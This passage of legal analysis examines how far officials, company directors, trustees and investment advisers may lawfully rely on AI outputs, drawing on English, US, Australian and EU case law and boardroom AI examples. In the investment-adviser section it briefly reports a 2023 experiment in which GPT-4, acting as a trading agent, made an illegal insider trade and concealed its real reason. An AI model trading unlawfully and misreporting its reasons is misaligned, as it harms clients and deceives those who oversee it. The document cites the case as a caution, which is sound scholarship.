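Samiul Huq argues that the duty covers the AI system as well as the applicant. The reliability of a machine learning system's output depends on its training data, design and testing. If an authority relies heavily on that output, information about whether the system is suitable and reliable may become central to a rational decision, and the authority would then have to obtain it. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. This could help people who fall outside the safeguards in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's data protection law because a human was meaningfully involved in the decision.

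Homelessness decisions illustrate the difference between suitability and reliability. Suppose a council must decide whether a homeless applicant is "vulnerable", which affects whether it has to house her. It buys a tool that predicts whether people will sleep rough in the next six months. Even if the predictions are very accurate, the tool might be unsuitable, since someone with a serious illness may be vulnerable even though her sister will let her sleep on the sofa. An official who treats the score as an answer has asked the wrong question, as the Secretary of State did in *Tameside*. A tool that does predict vulnerability might still be unreliable, perhaps because it was trained on data from another city with far more hostel places. An official who relies on that tool has asked the right question but hasn't taken reasonable steps to answer it.

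The official may need to be even more careful if the applicant asks for a review. Local Government Lawyer's *How AI could rewrite homelessness law* notes that the reviewing officer must "actively and independently reconsider the case". Running the same tool again would be a poor way to do that.

Even a question about reliability can have several right answers. Williams (2021), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, imagines a system that looks for suns among 23 shapes, 14 of which are suns and nine of which are lightning bolts. It labels seven shapes as suns and is right about four of them. Now let the suns be vulnerable applicants. The results can be described in at least four ways:

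| Measure | What it means here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all applicants classified correctly | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Sensitivity | Share of vulnerable applicants the system finds | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Specificity | Share of other applicants it correctly rejects | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Precision | Share of those it calls vulnerable who really are | 4 of 7 (57%) |

As with the risk threshold for nurseries, the choice depends on which mistake is worse. A council that most wants to avoid missing vulnerable people should worry about the ten the system missed. Williams makes the same point about cancer tests, where a missed cancer may matter more than overall accuracy. A council may therefore learn very little from a supplier's claim that its tool is "90% accurate".

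Sometimes an official doesn't need statistics to see that something is wrong with a system's output. Butler describes how the Home Office asked a testing company to identify cheating in English-language tests for student visas. The company's voice-recognition software flagged 97% of 58,000 results as suspected cheating, and the Home Office relied on its findings to withdraw thousands of visas. Almost anyone could have seen that such a high rate needed checking.

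The Court of Appeal has already required something close to what Samiul Huq proposes, although on a different legal basis. In *Bridges* (2020), which Lord Sales discusses in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), a campaigner challenged the South Wales police's use of live facial recognition. A lower court had found no evidence that the software discriminated, but the Court of Appeal ruled against the police because they hadn't satisfied themselves, directly or through independent verification, that it had no unacceptable racial bias. That duty came from equality legislation, which requires public authorities to consider discrimination. *Tameside* imposes no such specific duty, but *Bridges* shows that a court can expect a public body to investigate its software before anybody proves a fault.

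According to Samiul Huq, Paul Craig's textbook *Administrative Law* (2025) argues for a stronger duty to inquire when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts that the usual *Wednesbury* standard, under which courts intervene only when an authority has acted irrationally, is enough. As an alternative, he suggests more searching review when AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard is enough. An authority that relies more on AI needs more information to decide rationally, so the standard becomes more demanding in practice.

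They would probably agree about a council that did no checking, but their disagreement would matter more for a council that did some. Suppose the supplier had tested its tool on 5,000 people in another city, and the council read the results but didn't try the tool on its own past cases. The *Wednesbury* standard would probably protect the council, because a reasonable authority might have been satisfied with that. A more searching court could ask why the council hadn't spent a week running a few hundred old files through the tool. Craig's approach seems better suited to decisions like these, where the applicant could lose her home and the test would take little time. But it would require judges to decide how much software testing is enough, which they aren't especially qualified to do.

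It would also be strange to expect every caseworker to investigate the software. An agency could do this centrally and tell its staff what the system is bad at. Each official would still have to notice when a case falls outside what the agency tested. Sales suggests that courts should examine whether the human decision-maker considered how relevant the system's inputs were, how accurate it was in live use, what important factors it left out, and how uncertain the link was between its inputs and its predictions. The nursery official could say what important factors the system left out only if she had opened the file.

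An applicant may struggle to prove any of this. Judicial review in England normally involves no live witnesses and no general order to disclose documents. Instead, the public authority has a *duty of candour* to explain fully the relevant facts. As Sales says, this works less well when the authority doesn't understand its own system. He expects courts to need more expert evidence and sometimes cross-examination, which would make these cases slower and more expensive.

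### The one who decides must hear

American courts dealt with a similar problem in a long dispute over the Kansas City stockyards. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum rates that agents there could charge for selling livestock. The statute entitled the agents to a full hearing, and they alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence and arguments. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the rates would be invalid if this were true because, as Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "the one who decides must hear".

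He didn't mean this literally, since the Secretary could let an examiner take the evidence and competent subordinates sift and analyse it. But the Secretary had to consider the evidence himself before reaching his conclusion. An official can therefore use a summary, at least if it helps her consider the evidence and doesn't replace her own consideration of it. The same difficulty arises when judges read AI summaries of the papers in a case.

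The dispute returned to the court in 1938. The record ran to over 10,000 pages, and the Secretary had testified that he dipped into it, read the agents' briefs and talked to his staff. The court struck down the rates because he had adopted findings prepared by the officials who argued the government's side without giving the agents a chance to answer them, not because he had read too little. By analogy, an applicant might have a stronger complaint about never seeing an AI system's proposed findings than about how much of the record the official read.

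The agents' lawyers later questioned the Secretary in detail about how he had studied the record and consulted his subordinates. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said the questioning should never have happened. Courts don't question judges about how they reach their decisions, and Justice Frankfurter thought administrators deserved the same respect. Later cases allow exceptions, for example when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

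Together, these cases impose a duty to consider the evidence but make it hard to find out whether an official has done so. AI systems might change that, because software can record that an official opened a 300-page file for 40 seconds before approving a refusal, and nobody would have to question her. It isn't clear that a court would look at such a log. The agency's lawyers could argue that it is another way of examining her thinking, and the applicant could reply that it shows only what she did.

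### Advice or subdelegation

In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had unlawfully let state regulators make some decisions that Congress had assigned to the FCC. The decisions were about which parts of their networks established telephone companies had to share with competitors. The court presumed that an agency could delegate decisions to its own subordinates unless Congress indicated otherwise, but it required the agency to show that Congress had authorised any delegation to outsiders. It was concerned that delegating to outsiders would make it less clear who was accountable.

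The court accepted that outsiders could gather facts and give advice, provided the agency made the final decision. But it warned that an agency couldn't "rubber-stamp" outsiders' decisions and call them advice. A vague claim that the agency could review those decisions wouldn't be enough either.

This goes further than the English cases on which Butler relies, because formally keeping the last word may not be enough. AI is hard to classify here, since a system that runs inside an agency is somewhat like a subordinate, but the company that built it is an outsider. The comparison with a subordinate is reasonable if the agency sets the standards, tests the system and can change it. If the supplier decides what counts as a serious breach and updates the model without telling anyone, the agency's position is more like the FCC's.

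Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies can use machine learning within existing American administrative law, even for some quite automated decisions, if they use it responsibly. Part of their argument concerns the constitutional rule that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs* (2025) describes this rule and adds that Congress must be especially explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. A machine learning system needs a precisely stated goal, such as minimising errors in predicting breaches. Coglianese and Lehr pointed out that such a goal is more definite than the broad statutory language courts have often accepted.

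They also argued that courts distrust delegation to private parties because those parties may serve their own interests, whereas an algorithm has none. Agencies already rely on measuring instruments, and an official who uses a predictive model may be doing something similar. To judge fairness, American courts weigh the individual's interest, the risk of error and the government's interest in efficiency, so a more accurate system could do well on that test.

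This argument works best for the systems that existed when it was written. An agency that trains a model to predict breaches has to say what counts as a breach, but an official who asks a general-purpose language model "Should we license this nursery?" hasn't stated a precise goal, so the answer depends on criteria the official didn't choose. The comparison with a measuring instrument is also weaker, because measuring instruments don't recommend whether to grant a licence. Even if the software has no interests of its own, a supplier that sells the same tool to nursery chains has a reason not to make it too strict. These points make it more important that officials set the standard and check the result, but they don't show that using a language model is unlawful.

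### Whether a decision needs a mind

These rules assume that somebody has made a decision. In *Pintarich*, the Australian case about the tax office's mistaken letter, the majority held that a decision requires a mental process. If other courts followed that view, a fully automated refusal might not count as a decision.

The requirement could hurt the people it seems to protect. Pintarich wanted the letter to count as a decision because it was in his favour, but the requirement let the tax office disown a letter its own system had produced. An agency could in principle do the same whenever its software granted a licence by mistake. If an automated refusal weren't a decision, an applicant might also have trouble appealing against it. Parliaments can prevent such problems by legislating. Australia's Migration Act, for instance, treats certain decisions made by a computer program as the minister's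 own.

The majority's test also gives little guidance on how much thinking a decision requires. Since the nursery official meant to refuse, a court could find that she had made a decision and then ask, under *Tameside*, whether she knew enough to make it. This seems a better approach to her case, because the court would assess the quality of her inquiry and wouldn't need a theory of what goes on in a mind. Sinclair (2025) observes in *Struggling to combat the code* that automation has amplified ambiguities already present in administrative procedure. Courts never had to say how much thought a valid decision requires when only people could make one.

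Canada's Federal Court has given little weight to the software an official uses. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant who was refused a work permit to start a business in Canada objected to the use of Chinook, a tool that helps visa officers process applications, and questioned its reliability. The judge found that an officer had made the decision, although it "had input assembled by artificial intelligence". He held that the court should ask whether the decision was fair and reasonable, regardless of any use of AI, because to do otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

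Canada's immigration department says that Chinook displays information from its case system in a spreadsheet, and that the tool does not use AI or make decisions. If so, the case was easy, and we may not learn much from it about a system that recommends refusal. The reasoning in that case is more troubling when the tool does more, because a refusal can seem sound even though it depends on a false statement in an AI summary, and a judge who looks only at the decision and the record may not notice. Samiul Huq's approach would at least require the authority to ask how often its system makes such mistakes.

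### What agencies use AI for

Agencies already use AI to help prepare legal decisions. In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration introduced a language model tool called Elsa. The agency said that Elsa could summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code, and that staff were using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols and identify priorities for inspection. Officials still decide whether to approve a drug or inspect a factory. But a list of priorities is a recommendation, and an inspector may never look closely at a factory that Elsa ranks near the bottom. In July, CNN reported that some employees had found Elsa making up studies. In Britain, a decision would be open to serious challenge under *Tameside* if the reviewer had relied on such a study without looking it up.

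ProPublica reported in January 2026, from agency records and interviews with staff, that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations. At a demonstration, staff heard that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Human officials would still review the draft and decide whether to issue the rule. Under American law they must also consider significant public comments and explain their choices, so it matters whether they work out the reasons or only check the wording. An official who has chosen a safety standard and asks Gemini to turn it into legal language is using it much as she would use a clerk. If she also asks Gemini to propose the standard, she must decide whether it is right as part of the remaining 10% to 20% of the work.

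In Nevada, referees decide appeals about unemployment benefits. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses using AI to write the referees' justifications and treats thinking as a duty that officials can't delegate. A referee who has heard the appeal and reached a view could reasonably use software to tidy up her reasons. If the software writes the reasons before she has reached a view, they become hers only if she checks them against the evidence and is still willing to change the result.

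## How far may directors, trustees and investment advisers rely on AI?

Company directors and trustees have clearer permission to rely on other people than public officials do, because legislatures have often written it into statute. A board can't do its work without trusting its accountants, and a trustee who knows nothing about shares serves the beneficiaries badly if she chooses investments herself. A fiduciary may therefore take advice and delegate tasks if she chooses her helpers carefully and supervises them. But she may not give up a discretion that belongs personally to her office, because whoever set up the trust or elected the board chose particular people for their judgement.

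These rules developed around brokers, lawyers and accountants, who owe duties of their own and whom a client can sue. Much of the difficulty in applying the rules to AI arises because software has no such duties.

### Directors and their experts

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law puts a company's business under the direction of its board. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide, describes the *business judgment rule*, under which courts defer to the decisions of directors who act loyally and carefully. Section 141(e) adds a defence for directors who rely in good faith on company records, staff or outside experts. Good faith is the most important condition of this defence and the hardest to define. According to *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), directors who rely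 on an expert must also believe that the advice is within the expert's competence and must have chosen the expert with reasonable care.

Suppose a board is thinking of selling the company, and an AI system values it at $400 million. The statute protects reliance on an expert "person". Delaware's general definition of that word covers companies and partnerships as well as individuals, but doesn't mention software. The directors would therefore do better to argue that they relied on somebody who vouched for the figure. That could be the supplier, if it sold them a professional valuation and not just a software licence, or the company's finance chief, if he presented the figure to the board.

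The wording of section 141(e) readily supports the argument about the finance chief. As worded, the conditions about competence and careful selection apply only to outsiders, and directors who rely on an employee's report need only good faith. So a valuation that would give directors no protection if they took it directly from an AI system might give them some if an employee read it out to them.

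*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) limits how far directors can rely on what they are told. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, had arranged to sell it for $55 a share, nearly 50% above the market price. He presented the deal to his board in a 20-minute talk. The directors had no valuation study and hadn't read the merger agreement, but they approved the sale after about two hours. The Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that they had been grossly negligent. Section 141(e) didn't protect them, because it covers "good faith, not blind, reliance", and they had asked very little about how the price was set.

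If they had asked, they would have learned that Van Gorkom had tested whether a buyer could finance $55 a share out of the company's own cash flow, not what the company was worth. A board can make the same mistake with an AI valuation, for example by taking the system's estimate of a quick-sale price for the company's value. Directors can ask what the system's figure measures without understanding the software.

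In a later case about a Disney executive's severance pay, *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court listed ways for shareholders to defeat the reliance defence. One is to show that the directors didn't in fact rely on the expert, so a director who never opened the AI report can't use the defence. Another is to show that the board missed an issue so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised. If the AI valuation left out the company's largest factory and the board didn't notice, the board would lose the defence even if it had chosen the system carefully.

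Delaware directors rarely pay damages for carelessness out of their own pockets. The year after *Van Gorkom*, the state let companies release directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, and many have. The release doesn't cover disloyalty or bad faith. A director who misreads an AI report therefore probably won't have to pay damages, but one who knowingly stops doing her job and lets the system decide for her may have to.

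British law has a more direct rule in section 173 of the Companies Act 2006, which requires a director to "exercise independent judgment". She can take advice from a person or a machine, but must decide for herself whether to follow it. The section makes exceptions for agreements the company has properly entered into and for conduct its constitution authorises. Shareholders could therefore conceivably adopt a constitution that requires directors to follow an AI system's recommendations on, say, dividends. That might satisfy section 173, but the directors would still owe a separate duty of care, and following a system they knew to be faulty would probably breach it.

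Directors must do some tasks themselves, however good their advisers are. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), an Australian case, the directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that classed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management and the auditors had missed the error too. Justice Middleton held that the directors should have caught it, since the law required them to approve the accounts and they knew about the debts. He didn't accept the volume of board papers as an excuse, because a board can control what it receives. A board can sensibly use an AI system to shorten its papers, but *Healey* suggests that the directors must still read the accounts themselves.

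### Decisions that no rule settles

How much a board can leave to a system also depends on the kind of decision. *AI and Strategic Decisions* (Mozzarelli and Schneider, 2026) distinguishes "complete" decisions from "incomplete" ones. In a complete decision, people have set the criteria beforehand and only need to apply them, as when a bank flags every payment whose money-laundering score exceeds a set threshold. A company can automate such decisions almost fully, because a human supervisor can check each result against the rule.

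Decisions about a merger or a new director are incomplete, in the sense that people can frame the question in many ways, each framing may lead to a different answer, and no rule fixes which one is right. Mozzarelli and Schneider give the example of a system that helps to choose board members. It may have too little data about something it measures, such as how many sick days a candidate will take, or it may leave out something more important, such as whether two candidates can work together. Better data would help with the first problem, but a system that leaves out the second factor can still pick the wrong board even if it optimises perfectly.

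They argue that a human monitor is a poor safeguard for decisions like this. The monitor has no rule to check the output against, so she would have to make the whole decision again to know whether the system is right. They compare her to the driver of a self-driving car whose software disengages just before a crash.

Corporate law also manages directors through methods that suit human beings. It can make them personally liable, and it can require the whole board to debate a decision so that no single person makes it. Mozzarelli and Schneider write that "the algorithm optimises, but the board weighs". If an AI system effectively makes the choice before the board meets, the debate comes too late to do much good.

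Their claim that AI systems work only in narrow domains fits the systems of a few years ago better than current language models, which can read a merger agreement and raise the question of whether two directors will get on. Human boards also work with incomplete information and sometimes ignore what matters most. Their argument about aims is stronger. If the directors haven't settled how much they care about keeping a factory open, the system can't find the answer in any document, and its recommendation will settle the matter for them.

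Mozzarelli and Schneider propose that a decision made with AI should be "legally equivalent" to one made without it, and that lawyers should compare how people work with the system to how they would properly work with each other. They don't want to ban AI from strategic decisions, partly because people would use it secretly. They cite a 2023 survey of 14,000 workers in which more than a quarter used generative AI at work, over half of them without their employer's formal approval.

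Mozzarelli and Schneider leave most of the criteria for later research, but the idea already helps with some cases. The Trans Union directors would have fared no better if a chatbot had given them the 20-minute talk. A harder case, from Mozzarelli and Schneider's own examples, is an independent director who is supposed to check on the executives but may have to do it through an AI system. If the executives chose that system and decide what goes into it, she is like an auditor who sees only the invoices that management gives her.

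### AI systems in the boardroom

A few companies have given AI systems a place at board meetings. The systems' titles are a poor guide to their power, and the one with the lowest formal position may have had the most.

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, introduced an algorithm called Vital. The press reported that it had a vote on investments. As Mozzarelli and Schneider explain, it wasn't legally a director, and the board members treated it as an observer. But *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) quotes the firm's managing director as saying that the board had agreed not to make "positive investment decisions without corroboration by Vital".

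As long as the directors kept to their agreement, Vital could effectively veto any investment, although it couldn't make one. Like the housing minister's policy in *Lavender*, the agreement made the decision depend on someone else's approval. The directors hadn't lost their power for good, because they could have abandoned the agreement at any meeting. But until they did, Vital in effect made the decisions not to invest.

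Aiden Insight has a more modest formal role. International Holding Company (IHC), a large Abu Dhabi investment group, announced that the system would attend board meetings as a non-voting observer, analysing data and commenting during discussions (IHC, 2024). A year later, its chief executive said that executives had "adopted and implemented" Aiden's recommendations (IHC, 2025). The system was also generating reports and managing workflows. IHC did not say how many recommendations the executives had rejected, but a company announcing a new product has little reason to do so. If Aiden has much influence, it may come more from its work with managers, who can act on a recommendation without a vote, than from the board meetings.

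SKAI belongs to Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, whose only shareholder is the government. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) presented SKAI as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights". According to the fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, SKAI joined the board on 26 September 2025 and took part in six of the seven meetings held by the end of the year.

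It isn't clear that SKAI can legally be a director. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025), the Kazakh lawyer Ospanov points out that the country's company law allows only a "natural person" to sit on a board. Delaware has the same requirement. The Fund told minority shareholders that a special statute lets its shareholder elect the board, but Ospanov answers that this settles who chooses the directors, not who is eligible.

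Ospanov also asks who signs SKAI's ballot when the board votes without meeting. Directors may not delegate their functions, so a court might find improper delegation if an employee fills in the form. The problem could arise often, since the board held 16 of its 21 sessions in 2025 this way. He advises investors who do business with the Fund to seek written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision in which SKAI took part.

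In its own documents, the Fund doesn't treat SKAI quite like the other directors. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, including SKAI, but the four it calls independent directors are all human. *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a notice from the Kazakh stock exchange KASE, says the board has "eight people", which seems to include the software.

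Even a valid vote would give SKAI little power by itself. The board decides by simple majority, so when all eight members vote, a proposal needs five votes, and SKAI changes the result only if exactly four of the other seven are in favour. If those seven voted by coin toss, that would happen about 27% of the time (35 of 128 cases). The actual board presumably splits this closely much less often, because the prime minister chairs it and the government owns the company.

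SKAI could have more influence through what it tells the other directors than through its vote. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes it as analysing the board's decisions since 2008 and the Fund's investments. At its first meeting, SKAI reported that the Fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, according to the government's account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025). The account mentions no vote by SKAI. It gives the earlier year's figures as 414 contracts with 516 producers, and it is hard to see how there could be fewer contracts than producers. This may only be a slip in the press release, but a human director should ask about such a discrepancy before relying on the 75%.

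### What a trustee may hand over

Trust law used to be stricter than company law about delegation, and it has relaxed most for investments. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of American law, sets out the modern position in section 80. A trustee must perform her responsibilities personally, except where a prudent person of comparable skill might delegate them. She must be equally prudent in choosing the agent, setting the terms and supervising the work.

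In England and Wales, the Trustee Act 2000 sets a firmer limit on delegation. Trustees of a private family trust can appoint an agent to manage the investments, but the Act doesn't let them delegate decisions about whether or how to distribute the trust's assets. A trustee could therefore let a firm run the portfolio, but couldn't, under the Act, let it decide whether to pay one grandchild's medical bills or another's university fees.

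Trustees who delegate investment management need a written agreement and a policy statement on how the agent should invest in the trust's interests. They must keep the arrangement under review. They aren't liable for the agent's mistakes unless they were careless in appointing the agent or reviewing the arrangement.

The Act assumes that the agent is a "person". A trustee can appoint an investment firm that uses AI, but not the AI system itself, because a firm can sign the agreement and be sued for breaking its terms. If she types the family's details into a chatbot and buys what it suggests, she hasn't delegated anything, and the choice of investments is legally hers alone.

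Before investing, trustees must normally obtain and consider "proper advice", meaning advice from a person they reasonably believe to be qualified by ability and practical experience. A chatbot does not easily fit that definition, even if its information about bonds is better than an accountant's, so a trustee who consults only a chatbot may not have taken proper advice. Trustees can go without advice if they reasonably conclude that it is unnecessary, as it might be for a small sum going into a savings account.

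She must give real consideration to the decisions that she has to make herself. In *Turner v Turner* (1984), a man had set up a trust with members of his family as trustees, and for years they signed whatever documents he put in front of them, not understanding that they had any choice. The court set aside the gifts they had made from the trust because they had never considered whether to make them. It didn't have to decide that the gifts were unwise. The trustees had meant to sign, just as the nursery official meant to refuse, but their intention didn't make the gifts valid.

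In *Pitt v Holt* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that trustees who conscientiously follow apparently competent professional advice don't breach their duty merely because the advice turns out to be bad. So a trustee who questions her adviser and then accepts a poor recommendation may be legally safer than one who signs a good recommendation without reading it. It is doubtful whether the ruling would protect someone who conscientiously followed an AI system with no professional involved.

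### When a model gives the investment advice

American investment advisers owe their clients duties of care and loyalty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, and these duties don't change when an AI model produces the recommendation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates advisers, interpreted the duties in 2019. Wayne Wang explains in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulating Algorithmic Accountability in Financial Advising* that care means giving advice in the client's best interest, seeking the best terms for trades and monitoring the account as agreed. Loyalty means putting the client first and dealing with conflicts of interest, usually by disclosing them fully and getting the client's informed consent.

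*Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management*, an overview by the law firm Venable, concludes that a careful adviser must understand how the model works, test its assumptions and keep checking its performance. It compares an adviser who skips this to one who relies on an outside analyst without vetting him. The comparison is helpful because nobody expects an adviser to know how an analyst's brain works, only what he is good at and how his past advice turned out. Similarly, an adviser who uses a model needs to know how it performs for clients like the one she is advising. A model that does well for people in their thirties may be dangerous for a widow who needs her savings in two years.

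A model's explanation of its output can't replace testing. Wang mentions a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trading agent, made an illegal insider trade and then concealed the real reason. Current models are very different, but an adviser still can't assume that the reason a model gives for recommending a fund is the real one.

Loyalty is a separate problem, because an accurate model can still produce recommendations that go against the client's interests. Suppose a firm's model correctly picks the best of ten funds for each client, but the firm owns all ten, and the client would have done better with a fund outside that list. A firm could also include its own profit in what the model maximises.

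A case involving simpler software shows how this can work. In 2022 Charles Schwab's advisory businesses agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges about an automated investment service, without admitting or denying them. The service kept part of each client's money in cash. According to the SEC, Schwab told clients that a disciplined method determined the amount of cash, while Schwab's own analysis showed that the cash would lower their returns in most market conditions. Schwab made money by lending the cash through its own bank. The problem was the portfolio's design, and it would have existed even if the software had produced every client's portfolio exactly as designed.

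In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring firms that use predictive technology to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest, not just disclose them. Wang argues that the proposal was too broad, because it could have covered an ordinary spreadsheet, and that AI creates no really new conflicts between advisers and clients. He suggests instead that firms publish comparisons of how their AI and non-AI recommendations perform. The SEC withdrew its proposal in June 2025, so the older duties still apply.

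Disclosure can work if the firm knows what to disclose. According to the SEC, Schwab had done the analysis and could have told its clients. In practice, the duty of loyalty also requires a firm to test its model by comparing the model's choices with what an independent adviser would recommend. A firm that has never done this can only warn that the model "may" favour the firm's products, and a client can hardly give informed consent to that.

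### Voting other people's shares

Investment managers also vote their clients' shares at company meetings, on matters such as directors' pay and mergers. They have long bought recommendations from *proxy advisers*, firms that analyse what is on the ballot. Fortune (2026) reported in January that JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $7 trillion, had dropped the two largest proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, and would rely "solely" on Proxy IQ, its own AI platform.

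Other accounts give the software a smaller role than casting votes. According to Private Banker International, an internal memo described Proxy IQ as a tool that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produces recommendations for portfolio managers. The break with proxy advisers applies only to the firm's "U.S. voting process", according to the memo as quoted by Banking Dive.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) make named groups of people responsible for the votes. On some matters, committees of senior staff have approved a rule that fixes the vote in advance. Staff can override the rule in a client's interest, but they have to record the override and may have to refer it to a committee. On these matters, Proxy IQ can do little more than apply a standard that people have set, which Mozzarelli and Schneider would call a complete decision.

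Votes on executive pay, mergers and contested elections have no fixed answer. An administrator decides whether to send each one to the portfolio managers or settle it from the firm's past experience with similar votes. Proxy IQ probably has most influence over the votes that never reach a portfolio manager, because fewer people look at them. The firm still delegates some votes entirely, to people at outside voting services rather than to AI, for instance for certain index funds or where it has a conflict of interest.

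Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees investment managers, said in a January 2026 speech that many managers treat a proxy adviser's recommendations as default votes, and that overriding any default takes effort. He asked whether clients get any benefit from a manager's expertise if the manager's votes on non-routine matters nearly always match the adviser's standard policy. Daly was speaking for himself, not the Commission. The CLS Blue Sky Blog published the text as *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*.

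The same question applies to Proxy IQ, and its override rate on pay and mergers would be a good first thing to examine. A low rate would be less worrying than with an outside proxy adviser if the system was applying JPMorgan's own views, but somebody would have to check that it was. The bank also does business with many of the companies whose shares it votes, so replacing an outside adviser's recommendations with an in-house system removes the adviser's conflicts of interest but not the bank's own.

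Daly favors AI agents that would read hundreds of ballots and recommend votes according to the manager's values at almost no cost, provided people review the output. He also reminds managers that they can agree with clients not to vote where voting isn't worth the expense. Cheap recommendations weaken that reason for abstaining, and they may also lead managers to cast many votes that nobody has thought about.

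### The trustee's minutes

Suppose an English trustee holds £600,000 for two grandchildren. The elder is 17 and will need £15,000 a year for three years of university. The younger is nine and has a medical condition that may lead to sudden bills. An authorised advisory firm sends the trustee a portfolio that its AI system has proposed, with 60% in shares, 30% in a bond fund and 10% in cash. She accepts it. She might write in her minutes, "The trustee considered the report and approved the recommended portfolio." That record would not show whether she had exercised her own judgement, because the Turner trustees, who exercised none, could have signed it too.

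No statute prescribes the contents of such minutes, but to show that she relied on the proposal and didn't surrender her judgement to it, they should record:

1. **The purpose.** She was investing for both grandchildren, and she noted when each was likely to need money.
2. **The adviser.** She names the firm that stands behind the proposal, and says why she thought it qualified and what she asked about how its system had performed for similar trusts.
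3. **The information.** She lists what the system was told. Its first proposal left out the medical condition, so she had the firm run it again.
4. **The fit.** The £60,000 in cash covers the £45,000 of fees and leaves £15,000 for medical bills. If shares fell by 30%, the fund would lose £108,000, or 18% of its value. She thought this acceptable because the younger child won't need most of the money for years.
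5. **An alternative.** She considered holding 40% in shares and rejected it because the fund would probably grow too slowly for the younger child.
6. **Conflicts.** The bond fund belongs to the advisory firm and charges 0.40% a year, against 0.15% for a similar fund elsewhere. On £180,000 the difference is £450 a year, so she asked for the cheaper fund.
7. **Review.** She will look at the portfolio again in six months, or sooner if the younger child's health changes.

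She changed one fund, but if the firm had offered the cheaper fund to begin with, she could have approved the whole proposal and still have made the decision, because the entries about cash and possible losses could have led her to refuse.

An AI system could also write all seven entries for her in a few seconds, and they would look just as good. A court that suspected this would want to see her emails asking about the bond fund, or hear her explain why £15,000 seemed enough for the medical bills. If she kept the first proposal, which omitted the medical condition, and her message asking the firm to run it again, she would have better evidence than the minutes.

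## When do European and British law treat an AI output as the decision?

The trustee's minutes protect the trustee if a beneficiary sues, whereas data protection law gives rights to the person a decision affects. In the European Union (EU) and Britain, some of those rights apply only if software made the decision alone. Whether they apply therefore depends on whether an AI output was the decision or just something a human decision-maker considered.

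### The word "solely"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use information about identifiable people. Article 22 gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.

An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if she explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records. Other articles entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

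On a literal reading, she loses all of this if a person makes the decision after even a brief look at a recommendation. An agency could then avoid Article 22 by paying somebody to click "approve".

European data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, an employee who routinely applies an automated result without real influence on it doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The nursery official had the authority, but she considered only a two-page summary, so her refusal was probably a solely automated decision by this standard.

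Article 22 protects only individuals. If a company had applied to run the nursery, it would have no rights under the article, and neither would a company whose board followed an AI system's advice about a merger.

### The refused loan

The 2018 guidelines deal with a reviewer who adds nothing, but they are less helpful when one company produces a score and another acts on it, as in German consumer credit. SCHUFA, a private company, estimates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA.

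OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She challenged the commissioner in court in Wiesbaden, and the court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

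The answer came in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. The court went through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. It must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so this condition was met.
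3. It must have legal effects or affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

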